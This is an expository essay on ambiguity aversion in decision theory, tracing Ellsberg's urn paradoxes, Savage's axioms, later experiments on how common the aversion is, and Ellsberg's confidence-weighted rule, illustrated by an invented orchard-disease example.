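# Ambiguity aversion as a reason to keep a familiar explanatory framework

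## Risk, ambiguity and explanatory frameworks

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for options with known probabilities over comparable options with unknown ones. It became a standard topic of decision theory after Daniel Ellsberg argued in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) that many reasonable people have this preference and keep it on reflection. Ellsberg also noticed that people usually know the odds of a familiar course of action better than those of an innovation, so a person who dislikes unknown odds will favour whatever is already in use. The same aversion can lead people to keep a familiar explanatory framework when a rival looks better.

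In an invented case, an adviser has to tell an apple grower how to treat a disease that kills trees. For forty years advisers have blamed waterlogged soil and told growers to drain their land, and drainage has succeeded in 60 per cent of the several thousand orchards on record. On a newer account, the cause is a fungus that beetles carry. Growers have treated ten orchards against the beetles and saved seven. The best estimate of the new treatment's chance of success is therefore 0.70, against a known 0.60 for drainage. But with only ten orchards treated, one standard method gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.40 to 0.90, and the adviser cannot confidently rule out anything in that range. On the best estimates she should recommend the beetle treatment, but a cautious adviser might still recommend drainage, and it is not obvious that she would be wrong.

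### Options, outcomes and expected utility

Decision theorists describe such a choice in terms of options, states and outcomes. An *option* is something a decision maker can choose, whose outcome depends on facts not yet known. A *state* is one complete description of those facts, and an *outcome* is what happens to the decision maker, given the option and the state. The statistician Leonard Savage explained the terms with an omelet in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first edition 1954). A cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. The outcomes below are Savage's, but the numbers are invented.

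| Option | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelet (10) | no omelet, five good eggs lost (0) |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelet, saucer to wash (9) | five-egg omelet, saucer to wash (7) |
| Throw away | five-egg omelet, one good egg lost (7) | five-egg omelet (8) |

Each number is a *utility*, a measure of how much the cook wants that outcome. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer. The *expected utility* of an option is its average utility, with each state weighted by its probability:

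$$EU(f) = \sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s))$$

Here *f(s)* is the outcome of option *f* in state *s*. If one egg in ten is rotten, breaking the egg into the bowl has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.0, compared with 8.8 for breaking it into the saucer and 7.1 for throwing it away. If one egg in five is rotten, the figures are 8.0, 8.6 and 7.2, so the saucer is best. The saucer has a higher expected utility than the bowl whenever the probability of a rotten egg is above one in eight.

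So the right choice depends on a probability, which the calculation took as given. A farm that tests its eggs could supply that probability, but for many decisions nobody has comparable records.

### Where the probabilities come from

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) distinguished three kinds of probability. Some probabilities follow from symmetry, as with a fair die. Others come from statistics, as with an insurer's record of fires. The third kind are estimates, made when there is no valid way to group the case at hand with others. Knight's example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his works, a decision so unlike any other that no useful frequency exists. Knight called the measurable cases "risk" and the unmeasurable ones "uncertainty", though he allowed for every gradation between them. Drainage is a measurable case, like the insurer's fires,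 while the beetle treatment, with its ten orchards, falls somewhere between those fires and the manufacturer's decision.

In *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, a survey of the field, Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) argue that Knight was asking whether objective probabilities exist, and that he assumed people without them form personal estimates and act on those. They reject the view, which later writers often attribute to Knight, that people facing uncertainty have no probabilities in mind. The distinction mattered to Knight because firms can insure against measurable risks but not unmeasurable ones, and he used this to explain profit. Knight writes that in a single case there is "no difference for conduct" between measurable and unmeasurable risk. Yet he also insists that action depends as much on a person's confidence in an opinion as on how favourable the opinion is, and Ellsberg built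 on this second remark.

Another line of thought seemed to make Knight's distinction unnecessary. In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring a belief by how far a person is prepared to act on it. In the omelet example, if a cook has the utilities in the table, maximises expected utility and chooses the saucer, she must put the chance of a rotten egg at one in eight or more. But her choice also reflects her tastes, and she may choose the saucer because she hates waste, even though she thinks the egg is almost certainly fine.

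Machina and Siniscalchi set out Ramsey's method for separating belief from utility. It starts with a proposition that the person considers an even chance and whose truth she does not care about in itself. Her bets on that proposition yield a scale of utility. The next step is to find a bet on the belief in question that she values exactly as much as some sure outcome. If she is indifferent between a sure outcome of utility 7 and a bet with utility 10 if a claim is true and 0 if it is false, her degree of belief in the claim is (7 − 0)/(10 − 0), or 0.7. The method requires no statistics, so an adviser who had never seen a beetle trial would still assign a probability to success, provided her bets were orderly enough.

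Ramsey assumed that people maximise expected utility. Savage started only from a person's preferences between options. He proved that if those preferences obey certain axioms, the person chooses as though she had a utility scale and a single set of probabilities, and maximised expected utility. Her choices determine the probabilities uniquely. This theory is called *subjective expected utility*. The probabilities are personal, and Savage doubted that reasoning alone would lead two sensible people with the same information to agree on them. If everyone's preferences satisfied the axioms, the uncertainties Knight called unmeasurable could be measured by offering people the right bets.

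A single choice between bets is weak evidence of how likely a person thinks each outcome is. Ellsberg pointed out that someone who is indifferent between staking a prize on heads and staking it on tails may think them equally likely, or may look only at the worst outcome of each bet, which is the same for both. Telling these explanations apart takes a pattern of choices, which the axioms specify.

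*Complete ordering* requires that a person can compare any two options, either preferring one or being indifferent, and that the preferences never run in a circle. Savage defended it partly by introspection. Whenever he noticed that he preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, he felt much as he did on finding a contradiction in his beliefs, and he readily reversed one of the preferences. He saw some appeal in letting certain pairs of options be incomparable, but guessed that the idea would lead nowhere.

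The *sure-thing principle* requires that a choice between two options not depend on events in which both pay the same. In Savage's example, a businessman considering buying a property wonders whether the next election matters. He finds that he would buy whether the Republican or the Democrat won, so he buys without waiting for the result. A payoff table for the apple grower can also illustrate the principle, with payoffs in thousands of dollars. To keep the sums simple, the treatments and the frost insurance are free.

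| Option | No frost, soil is the cause | No frost, beetles are the cause | Late frost kills the crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat for beetles | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Drain, with frost insurance | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Treat for beetles, with frost insurance | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Complete ordering means that the grower can rank all four rows from best to worst, with ties allowed. The sure-thing principle requires a grower who prefers draining without insurance to prefer it with insurance too, because insurance changes only the frost column, and changes it equally for both treatments. Anyone who maximises expected utility follows this principle. The frost term is the same on both sides of each comparison and cancels, so the choice depends only on whether soil or beetles is the more likely cause.

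Savage wrote that, except perhaps for complete ordering, he knew of no principle beyond logic "that finds such ready acceptance" as the sure-thing principle. He meant both axioms as standards for checking his own decisions, and readily admitted that people's behaviour often departs from them. Ellsberg's bets on coloured balls lead many people to break the sure-thing principle.

### What a framework contributes

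A *framework* is a set of assumptions and models that someone uses to explain events and predict the results of actions. A *model* is one assignment of probabilities to the outcomes of each option. For example, the soil framework for an apple disease assumes that roots rot in standing water and recover in drained ground, and its working model gives drainage a 60 per cent chance of saving an orchard. The beetle framework is at an early stage and still contains many models. The new treatment succeeds 40 per cent of the time in one of them and 90 per cent of the time in another.

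A decision maker needs a framework before computing expected utility, because the framework supplies the probabilities used to compare options and shapes the list of possible states. An adviser who thinks only about soil, for example, will sort orchards into wet and dry and leave out beetles. Savage used the term "small worlds" for descriptions that ignore distinctions a larger description would draw. He thought it humanly impossible to plan even a picnic with every possible state in view, so everyone has to work in a small world. But he could give no criteria for selecting one and suspected that the choice comes down to judgment and experience. His axioms offer much less help in choosing a framework than in making choices within it.

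Savage had an answer for people who are unsure what an option would do. If a cook doesn't know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet, he wrote, she can count four states instead of two by combining each condition of the egg, good or rotten, with each answer to that question. The adviser can do the same with her rival accounts, and the frost table does this by making "soil is the cause" and "beetles are the cause" into states. The method works only if she can list the possible answers, and the trees may be dying of something that neither account mentions.

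She may therefore not know three things: which outcome will occur, which model is right, and whether any of her models is right. In the game theory thesis *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, Formenti (2026) adopts a similar division from the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Massimo Marinacci.

*Risk* is uncertainty with known probabilities. An adviser who recommends drainage faces risk when she knows that the orchard has a 0.60 chance of surviving but not whether it will survive. *Ambiguity* is uncertainty about which probabilities are right, as when ten trials cannot rule out any model from 0.40 to 0.90. Small samples are only one source of ambiguity. Ellsberg defined it by the amount, type, reliability and unanimity of a person's information, and observed that it can be high when evidence is plentiful but experts disagree. He expected to find it in the results of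 research and development and in the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent.

*Misspecification* is the case in which none of the models under consideration is correct. Suppose that all ten trial orchards lay in one dry valley, and that in wetter places rain spreads the fungus without any help from beetles. The true success rate in a wet valley might then be 0.20, which is outside the adviser's range and below any weighted average of 0.40 and 0.90. Formenti distinguishes misspecification from ambiguity by what the decision maker expects of further evidence. A decision maker facing ambiguity trusts that enough evidence would lead her to one of the models she already has, while one who fears misspecification does not.

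Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, treat this fear of misspecification as normal for anyone who uses models, since every model simplifies, and they formalize it in its own right. The fear applies to familiar frameworks too. The 0.60 for drainage comes from a count of orchards, which would stand even if waterlogging had never been the real cause, but the proportion may not hold next year. Knight remarked that confidence that past proportions will continue always rests on a further judgment beyond the statistics.

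### Ambiguity aversion and risk aversion

Disliking unknown odds is different from disliking risk, though the two are easy to confuse. An example of Ellsberg's, with prizes added, shows the difference. An American who knows nothing about cricket can choose $45 for certain, $100 if a fair coin lands heads, or $100 if England beat Australia. If he takes the $45 even though the coin bet pays $50 on average, he is risk averse. Expected utility theory readily explains this choice. An extra dollar usually matters less to a person the more he has, so $45 can easily have more than half the utility of $100.

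If the $45 is withdrawn, the two remaining bets both pay $100 or nothing, so the shape of his utility scale gives him no reason to prefer either. If he prefers the coin, he may think that England will probably not win. But suppose he also prefers the coin to a bet that pays $100 if England fail to win. He cannot consistently believe that England's chances of winning and of not winning are both below one half, so his objection is to betting on odds he does not know. This is ambiguity aversion, and a person can have it with or without being risk averse.

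Risk aversion does not explain the cautious apple adviser either. In a single orchard, each treatment either saves the trees or fails to. With only two possible outcomes, the treatment with the higher chance of success has the higher expected utility, however much she dislikes risk. If her probability of success is 0.70 for the beetle treatment and 0.60 for drainage, she should recommend the beetle treatment. To recommend drainage, she has to give extra weight to the possibility that the beetle treatment's chance of success is really 0.40.

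## Ellsberg's urns and the later experiments

The cricket example leaves room to argue about what the American really thinks of England's chances. Ellsberg's two best-known problems use urns of coloured balls instead, so everyone who faces them has the same information, and a reader can check each answer against the axioms.

### The two urns

Urn I contains 100 balls, each red or black, in a proportion the chooser does not know. The number of red balls could be anything from 0 to 100. Urn II contains exactly 50 of each colour. A bet pays $100 if a ball drawn at random from the urn is the colour bet on, and nothing otherwise.

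| Bet | Red ball | Black ball | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red from Urn I | $100 | $0 | unknown |
| Black from Urn I | $0 | $100 | unknown |
| Red from Urn II | $100 | $0 | 50% |
| Black from Urn II | $0 | $100 | 50% |

Most people do not care which colour they bet on in either urn. But whether they have to bet on red or black, they would rather draw from Urn II.

As with the cricket bets, no single set of probabilities fits those last two answers. Let *p* be the chance that a ball from Urn I is red. Someone who prefers red from Urn II must put *p* below ½. If she also prefers black from Urn II, she must put 1 − *p* below ½, and so *p* above ½. If she is also indifferent between the colours in Urn I, she must put *p* at exactly ½, which contradicts each of these preferences on its own.

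To find out which axioms are at fault, Ellsberg imagined marking each ball with the number of its urn and tipping all 200 into a single urn. Call the balls from Urn I "unknown" and those from Urn II "known". A woman with the usual preferences would rather win on the known red balls than on the unknown red balls. The axioms then take her through four steps:

1. Let the known black balls win as well, in both bets. The sure-thing principle says her preference must stay the same, so she prefers winning on all the known balls to winning on the unknown red and known black balls.
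2. Winning on all the known balls and winning on all the unknown balls are equally good to her, since each covers 100 of the 200 balls. By complete ordering she can swap one for the other. She now prefers winning on all the unknown balls to winning on the unknown red and known black balls.
3. The unknown red balls win in both of these bets. Let them lose in both. By the sure-thing principle, she prefers winning on the unknown black balls to winning on the known black balls.
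4. She is indifferent between red and black within each set. By complete ordering, she therefore prefers the unknown red balls to the known red balls, which is the reverse of where she began.

She has to give up either the sure-thing principle or complete ordering, or else change her mind about the urns.

A little evidence about Urn I does not remove the preference for Urn II. Ellsberg also asked people to suppose that they had drawn two balls from Urn I, one of each colour, or four, two of each. They would then pay somewhat more to draw from Urn I, but still much less than they would pay for Urn II. Ellsberg had been collecting answers for a long time before he discovered that Knight had imagined the same comparison. Knight thought that a man ignorant of the proportion would have to bet as if the chances were equal.

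### Three colours in one urn

Common choices in the second problem directly violate the sure-thing principle. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60 balls) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

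Very often, people prefer "red" to "black" and also prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Write *r*, *b* and *y* for the probabilities of the three colours. The first preference requires

$$r > b$$

and the second requires

$$b + y > r + y, \quad \text{so} \quad b > r.$$

Changing the prizes does not help, since every bet still has the same two payoffs.

The yellow column works like the frost column in the grower's table, so it should make no difference to the choice. But adding yellow changes how much the chooser knows about her odds. The chance of winning with "black" is somewhere between 0 and ⅔, and adding yellow makes it exactly ⅔. The chance of winning with "red" is exactly ⅓, and adding yellow makes it somewhere between ⅓ and 1. In each pair, people pick the bet whose odds they know.

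Every bet in both problems pays $0 at worst and $100 at best, so people cannot be choosing by the worst payoff or by any mixture of the worst and best. Ellsberg concluded that they were responding to the quality of their information about the odds, and he proposed a decision rule that takes account of that quality.

### The people Ellsberg asked

The evidence in the 1961 paper is informal. Ellsberg put hypothetical questions to people, many of them economists and decision theorists, "under absolutely nonexperimental conditions", and gave no counts. He argued that because Savage offered his axioms as standards, the way to test them is to ask people what they would do, show them where their answers conflict with the axioms, and give them time to reconsider.

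The economists Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson and the statistician Robert Schlaifer obeyed the axioms, or said they would. Jacob Marschak and Norman Dalkey broke them cheerfully. Howard Raiffa was inclined to break them, but felt guilty and went back to analyse the problem further. Savage himself broke the sure-thing principle and stood by his choice when last asked, and Ellsberg said he was "reluctant to try him again". A small minority broke the axioms in the opposite direction, preferring to draw from the unknown urn whichever colour they had to bet on.

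These were good people to ask about what reasonable people accept on reflection, because several had helped to build or defend the theory. Some still stood by choices that violated it. Their answers are poor evidence, though, of how common the preference is.

John Chipman, the economist who had supervised Ellsberg's undergraduate thesis, had already run a proper experiment, with matchboxes in place of urns. He did most of the work before Ellsberg began and published it in 1960. Ellsberg called the experiment almost identical to his two-urn problem and thought its results favoured his own hypothesis. Chipman instead explained them with a theory in which choices are partly random.

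### How common and how strong the aversion is

Experimenters have since run versions of the two problems hundreds of times. A 2015 review by Oechssler and Roomets covered 40 of these experiments and found that only slightly more than half of the subjects showed the ambiguity aversion that Ellsberg thought typical. *What I Disbelieve* (2026) reports this figure, but its own experiments, on stated disbelief, found much less aversion.

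Researchers can measure the strength of ambiguity aversion by asking people what sure sum they value as much as a bet. Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti did this in *Unraveling Ambiguity Aversion* with 84 actuaries at an international congress in Berlin and 125 students at Bocconi University in Milan. Subjects chose a colour and won if a card drawn from a deck matched it. The prize was €200 for the actuaries, one in ten of whom received a payment, and €20 for the students. On average, both groups valued a deck of unknown composition about 19 per cent below a deck that was half red and half black. At that rate, a student who valued the known bet at €10 would value the unknown one at about €8.10.

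The size and even the direction of the effect depend on the bet. *How much ambiguity aversion?* (Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, 2012) reports that, in earlier studies, aversion is strongest when the known chance of winning is moderate or high and when people see the two bets side by side. Some of those studies find that most people prefer the unknown odds when the bets are about losses. Aydogan and colleagues add that people often prefer unknown odds when a win is unlikely. The apple grower's case, with one treatment at 0.60 and the other at about 0.70, lies in the range where aversion is usual.

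Binmore and colleagues expected to find plenty of ambiguity aversion in their experiment but found little. They used the three-colour problem with cards in place of balls and white in place of yellow. For each of Ellsberg's two comparisons, they varied the proportion of red cards until the subject switched from one bet to the other. Someone who treats black and white as equally likely should switch in both comparisons when red makes up one third of the deck. Someone who dislikes ambiguity will still prefer "red" to "black" when red has fallen to, say, 28 per cent, and "black or white" to "red or white" when red has risen to, say, 38 per cent. The distance between the two switching points measures the aversion, and it is zero for anyone who obeys the sure-thing principle.

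The experimenters also tried to earn the subjects' trust, since a subject who suspects them of stacking the unknown deck has an ordinary reason to avoid it. They counted out the cards for a practice bet in front of the subjects and shuffled them by machine, and a subject turned over the winning card. The first version of the experiment ran at Harvard. The second, at University College London with 76 subjects in the laboratory, changed only the wording, from "not red wins" to "black and white win". Raiffa had pointed out that anyone facing Urn I can toss a coin to decide which colour to bet on, and then has exactly an even chance whatever the urn contains. In the first two versions, a clever subject could have got the same effect by betting on black in one question and on white in the matching one, so the third version removed such pairs of bets.

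The average distance between the switching points was 0.011, or about one percentage point, and individual averages ranged from −0.41 to 0.46. About a third of the observations fell in the small region around one third in both comparisons, far more than any rival principle could explain. Binmore and colleagues fitted a model in which people basically follow the sure-thing principle but sometimes deviate from it. In the version that fitted best, subjects gave the answer the principle required 90 per cent of the time when that answer was ambiguity-averse and 80 per cent of the time when it was ambiguity-seeking. A version with no bias was rejected at the 10 per cent level but narrowly escaped rejection at the 5 per cent level.

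This conflicts with other experiments less than it seems to. In the choice between "red" and "black" alone, 53, 68 and 73 per cent of observations in the three versions counted as strongly averse, close to the 60 to 70 per cent that other experimenters commonly report. The rate falls when a subject has to show aversion in both comparisons, as Ellsberg's argument requires. The method of payment may also have lowered measured aversion. The computer paid each subject for two bets picked at random, and work by Baillon, Halevy and Li in 2022 suggests that paying for randomly chosen bets can roughly halve measured aversion, because many people treat the random pick as a hedge. The third version blocked the simplest hedge but not every one. Answers also shifted between the first two versions, which posed logically identical questions. The wording or the different subjects may explain the shift,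 but in either case the preference is not very stable.

### A test of all the axioms

Ellsberg's problems test one or two axioms with a handful of choices. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, test the whole set of axioms, using data from an earlier experiment by David Ahn and colleagues in which each of 154 subjects made 50 choices. In every round the subject divided a budget among three accounts, only one of which would pay out. Subjects knew that one account had a one-in-three chance of paying out, but they knew only that the chances of the other two added up to two thirds. Account prices changed from round to round. For comparison, 168 other subjects did the same task knowing that each account had a one-in-three chance.

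A subject who puts equal amounts into the two unknown accounts escapes the ambiguity completely, since it no longer matters which of them pays. The Ellsberg pattern also has an equivalent here. Suppose the first unknown account costs less than the known account, and the subject still buys more of the known one. With a single set of probabilities, that makes sense only if she thinks the first unknown account has less than a one-in-three chance of paying. If she does the same when the second unknown account is cheaper, she must think its chance is below one third as well, and the two chances then add up to less than the required two thirds.

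Hardly anyone is perfectly consistent over 50 rounds, so Dembo and colleagues measure how much of each budget they would have to cut before a subject's choices fitted a given theory. A score of 0.96 means a cut of 4 per cent, which they read as the most the subject wasted through choices the theory cannot explain. The table gives the proportion of the 154 subjects who scored above 0.9 on each theory.

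| Theory | Subjects above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Subjective expected utility, each account at one third | 28.6% |
| Any sensible preference based on one third for each account | 44.8% |
| A simple rule for ambiguity, with one adjustable weight | 39.6% |
| Any sensible preference that allows more than one set of probabilities | 68.2% |

The simple rule gives weight α to the worse-paying of the two unknown accounts and 1 − α to the better-paying one. If α is ½, the rule is the same as subjective expected utility, and any higher value means ambiguity aversion. The best-fitting value was just above ½ for the typical subject and below 0.65 for nearly everyone, so aversion was mild on average, but subjects differed widely. One subject put almost equal amounts into the two unknown accounts in nearly every round, and scored 0.66 on subjective expected utility but 0.93 once the theory allowed more than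 one set of probabilities. The simple rule described 66 subjects better than any preference built on a single set of probabilities, described 69 worse, and tied for 19.

Most surprisingly, Dembo and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between subjects who knew all the odds and those who did not, either in how consistent their choices were or in how close they came to maximising expected utility. Much of what looks like a failure of Savage's theory under ambiguity would therefore have happened even with known odds. Ambiguity does change the way people depart from the theory. Allowing for more than one set of probabilities resolved more of the real subjects' inconsistencies than those of simulated subjects who made random mistakes. On this evidence ambiguity aversion is real, but a theory that assumes everyone has it would misdescribe about half of these subjects.

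### Whether complexity explains it

People who avoid bets with unknown odds may be struggling with bets that have more than one stage, rather than objecting to the unknown odds. Drawing from an urn of unknown composition can feel like a gamble on what is in the urn, followed by a gamble on the ball. In 2007 the economist Yoram Halevy found that students who avoided Ellsberg's unknown urn also tended to avoid two-stage bets whose odds were fully known. He suggested that Ellsberg's results came from a failure to combine the stages, which would make much of ambiguity aversion a mistake in calculating odds.

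Aydogan and colleagues tested this idea on actuaries because actuaries combine probabilities for a living. They offered bets on the fully unknown deck as well as two-stage bets. In the easy two-stage bets, the deck was either all red or all black, which leaves nothing to combine. In the harder ones, it was either 25 or 75 per cent red. Sometimes the two possible decks were equally likely, and sometimes subjects did not know how likely each was. The figures show how much less each group valued the bet than a bet on a deck known to be half red and half black.

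| Bet | Actuaries | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Two stages, known odds, easy | −0.7% | 1.0% |
| Two stages, known odds, harder | 2.3% | 13.6% |
| Two stages, unknown odds, easy | 12.1% | 13.0% |
| Two stages, unknown odds, harder | 10.6% | 18.1% |
| Fully unknown deck | 19.0% | 19.1% |

Complexity explains some of the students' behaviour but very little of the actuaries'. The students disliked bets that were harder to calculate, even when the odds were known. The actuaries barely did, yet they disliked the fully unknown deck as much as the students. Dislike of the harder known-odds bet correlated with dislike of the unknown deck among students (0.48), but barely among actuaries (0.11). The actuaries were also older, better educated and playing for more money, so training may not be the only difference. But both groups valued the easy bet with unknown odds 12 or 13 per cent lower, even though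 it required no calculation.

### The two-ball bet

In all the bets so far, the unknown option might have been worse. Urn I might hold only ten red balls, and someone betting on red has some reason to fear that. In *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, Jabarian and Lazarus (2023) used a bet in which the unknown urn cannot be worse. One urn holds 50 red and 50 blue balls, and the other holds red and blue balls in an unknown proportion. Participants draw a ball, put it back, and draw again from the same urn. They win $3 if the two balls match.

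If a fraction *p* of the balls is red, both draws are red with probability *p*² and both are blue with probability (1 − *p*)². The chance of a match is

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2.$$

The last term is a square, so it can't be negative. With 50 red balls out of 100, the chance of winning is exactly one half. With 60 it is 0.52, with 80 it is 0.68, and with 100 winning is certain. The unknown urn is therefore at least as good for this bet as the known urn, whatever it contains. Jabarian and Lazarus made every composition from 0 to 100 red balls equally likely, which gives the unknown urn an average chance of about 0.67, though participants did not know that. Raiffa's coin can't be used here either, because there is no colour to choose.

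The experiment ran online with 880 Americans, chosen to match the population in age and sex. Jabarian and Lazarus dropped 172 who failed a comprehension quiz or an attention check, or who gave very different values for the same bet, leaving 708. Participants valued each bet separately by saying which guaranteed amounts between $0 and $3 they would take instead. They valued most bets twice.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Average value |
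|---|---|---|
| One draw from the known urn, naming the colour | 50% | $1.18 |
| Two draws from the known urn, matching | 50% | $1.10 |
| Two draws from the unknown urn, matching | at least 50% | $1.01 |

Nearly 45 per cent of participants valued two draws from the known urn more highly than two draws from the unknown one. They never chose between the two side by side, so random error in the values would produce some such cases. But it would not produce an average gap of more than eight cents in favour of the known urn, which cannot be the better bet. The abstract gives a figure of 55 per cent, but that compares two draws from the unknown urn with a single draw from the known one. Half of the gap in that comparison also appears between one and two draws from the known urn, where nothing is ambiguous, so 45 per cent is the relevant figure for ambiguity.

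Participants who misunderstood the odds would not know that they were turning down the better bet, so much of the experiment checks for misunderstandings. They might think, for example, that a lopsided urn is bad for matching. To test this, Jabarian and Lazarus gave 179 participants partial information about the urn's contents. The participants valued an urn with 40 to 60 red balls at 99 cents, one with 60 to 100 at $1.32, and one with 95 to 100 at $2.08. Allowing for ties, 147 of the 179 put the three in the right order, so most understood that lopsided urns are good for matching. But someone could understand this about an urn full of red balls and not apply it to an urn whose main colour is unknown. Valuing these bets did not make the group less inclined to avoid the unknown urn, though only half of them saw these bets first, which weakens the comparison. In a similar experiment by Kuzmics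 and colleagues, which Jabarian and Lazarus discuss, about 48 per cent of subjects bet on an urn with a known 49 per cent chance of winning, when the coin trick would have given them a 50 per cent chance with the unknown urn. Explanatory videos did reduce the number of such choices in that experiment.

Participants might also mistakenly imagine that someone refills the urn between the draws. The data show no sign that they expected the refill to depend on the first ball, but they may have pictured two separate urns. A group of 192 valued a bet on one draw from each of two unknown urns, filled independently, almost the same as a bet on two draws from one unknown urn. With two urns, one might be mostly red and the other mostly blue, which would make a match unlikely. Jabarian and Lazarus reply that even with two urns the overall chance of a match is at least one half, provided the same procedure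 fills both. That is correct, but it would not reassure someone who was worried about the bad combination. They suggest a test in which participants learn that at least 95 of the 100 balls share a colour, but not which colour. Anyone picturing a single urn should pay a lot for that bet.

Complexity is harder to rule out as an explanation here than it was with the actuaries. Another 158 participants valued the matching bet on an urn that they knew the experimenters would fill at random, with every composition equally likely. That bet is unambiguous, with about a 0.67 chance of winning. Yet participants disliked it nearly as much as the ambiguous version, and the difference was not statistically significant. People who undervalue this bet have probably not worked out their chance of winning, and the same may be true of many who avoided the unknown urn. It would be worth testing actuaries with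 the same bet.

If even some of the 45 per cent did understand the bet, they present a problem for most theories of ambiguity aversion, which explain it as a fear of bad odds. In the simplest of these theories, a person judges each option by the lowest expected utility it might have, which is one half for both urns. A person who gives any weight to the better possibilities should prefer the unknown urn. So should anyone with a single set of probabilities, unless she is certain that the urn is evenly split, in which case she should be indifferent. None of these people has a reason to pay extra for the known urn. Jabarian and Lazarus conclude that people dislike ambiguity in itself, and not only because the odds might be bad.

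Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to showing people refuse an option that cannot be worse than the alternative. The equivalent in the orchard would be a choice between drainage, with a success rate of 0.60, and a beetle treatment whose rate could reasonably be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.90. The cautious adviser could no longer point to a possible success rate of 0.40, and the limits of the evidence about beetles would not justify her still recommending drainage.

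## Ellsberg's argument for familiar strategies

In the original orchard example, the cautious adviser does have reason to worry, because the beetle treatment's chance of success could reasonably be as low as 0.40. The last third of Ellsberg's 1961 paper is about choices like hers. He proposed a rule for weighing a best estimate against the worst that might reasonably be true, and pointed out that anyone who follows it will tend to favour what people already do.

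### What ambiguity is

In Ellsberg's definition of ambiguity, a person's confidence in her estimates depends on the amount, type, reliability and "unanimity" of her information. All four can be a problem in the orchard case. Ten treated orchards is a small amount of information. If the trials took place in greenhouses, it would be the wrong type. Growers who report their own results may be unreliable, and two plant pathologists who have read the same reports may disagree. Zappia (2015), in *Daniel Ellsberg on the Ellsberg Paradox*, illustrates lack of unanimity with an example from the doctoral thesis that Ellsberg finished in 1962. A panel of intelligence experts advises the President on Soviet weapons stocks. Each expert offers a precise set of probabilities, but the sets differ, so the President still does not know what odds to use.

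Ambiguity concerns how far a person can rely on a probability estimate, not how likely the event is. Any evidence about likelihood should already have gone into the estimate. One adviser might put the beetle treatment's chance of success at 0.70 after ten trials, and another might give the same estimate after ten thousand, but only the second has much reason to rely on it. Savage had noticed this too, and complained that his theory gave him no way to separate the probabilities he felt sure of from those he did not.

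Ambiguity also falls short of complete ignorance. Someone facing the three-colour urn knows that a third of the balls are red, and she can speculate about whether the experimenter has rigged the rest. Ellsberg assumed that a person can always weigh such considerations and reach a best estimate. He asked what she does next if she doesn't trust that estimate.

### The rule

An option's *best estimate* is its expected utility under the probabilities the decision maker finds most plausible. Usually she finds other probabilities almost as plausible and cannot confidently rule them out. The option's *worst reasonable expectation* is its lowest expected utility under any of these. Ellsberg thought that a person might feel surer of the worst reasonable expectation than of the best estimate, which could change with her mood from hour to hour.

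His rule is to give each option the value

$$\rho \times \text{best estimate} + (1-\rho) \times \text{worst reasonable expectation}$$

and choose the option with the highest value. The *confidence weight* ρ (the Greek letter rho) runs from 0 to 1 and measures her confidence in the best estimate. At 1 she simply maximises expected utility. At 0 she looks only at the worst reasonable expectation, which Ellsberg thought would waste whatever evidence she had.

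The worst reasonable expectation is different from the worst outcome. The trees may die under either treatment, so the worst outcomes are the same. But based on its known record, drainage has a 0.60 chance of success even on the most pessimistic reasonable view.

Ellsberg took the main ideas from two statisticians, Hodges and Lehmann. A very cautious statistician picks the procedure whose greatest average loss is smallest. In *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions* (1952), Hodges and Lehmann proposed a less strict standard. They would accept any procedure whose greatest average loss exceeds that minimum by no more than a set amount, and then choose the one that does best under probabilities guessed from previous experience. Limiting the worst case has much the same effect as giving it weight, and a stricter limit corresponds to a lower ρ. Ellsberg credited them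 with both the best-estimate probabilities and the confidence weight, which his own version of December 1960 had lacked. Statisticians still use the method. Koenker and Gu (2026), in *Robustifying Empirical Bayes*, apply it to make their results less sensitive to the probabilities they start from.

Ellsberg's rule did not catch on among decision theorists. Moscati and Zappia (2024), in *Between Worlds*, think this is probably because he never derived it from axioms about preferences, as Savage had done for expected utility. Later theorists supplied axioms for this rule and for several rivals.

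### The three-colour urn again

Ellsberg tried the rule on his urn of 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. He gave the $100 prize a utility of 6 and took one third for each colour as the best estimate. The reasonable range runs from no black balls to 60. (His own table swaps black and yellow, which leaves the figures unchanged.)

| Bet | Worst reasonable expectation | Best estimate | Value if ρ = ¼ | Value if ρ = ¾ |
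|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Black | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Red or yellow | 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Black or yellow | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With ρ at ¼, the sum for the bet on black is ¼ × 2 + ¾ × 0 = 0.5. Someone with this confidence weight prefers "red" to "black" and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Ellsberg often observed this pattern, which no single set of probabilities can produce.

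The rule avoids that obstacle by changing the weights from bet to bet. With ρ at ¼, a person betting on black acts as though the chance of a black ball were 1/12. If she bets on red or yellow, so that black would lose, she acts as though it were 7/12. Ellsberg called this conservatism, as distinct from pessimism. The bettor does not expect the worst, but she acts as though it were somewhat more likely than she thinks it is.

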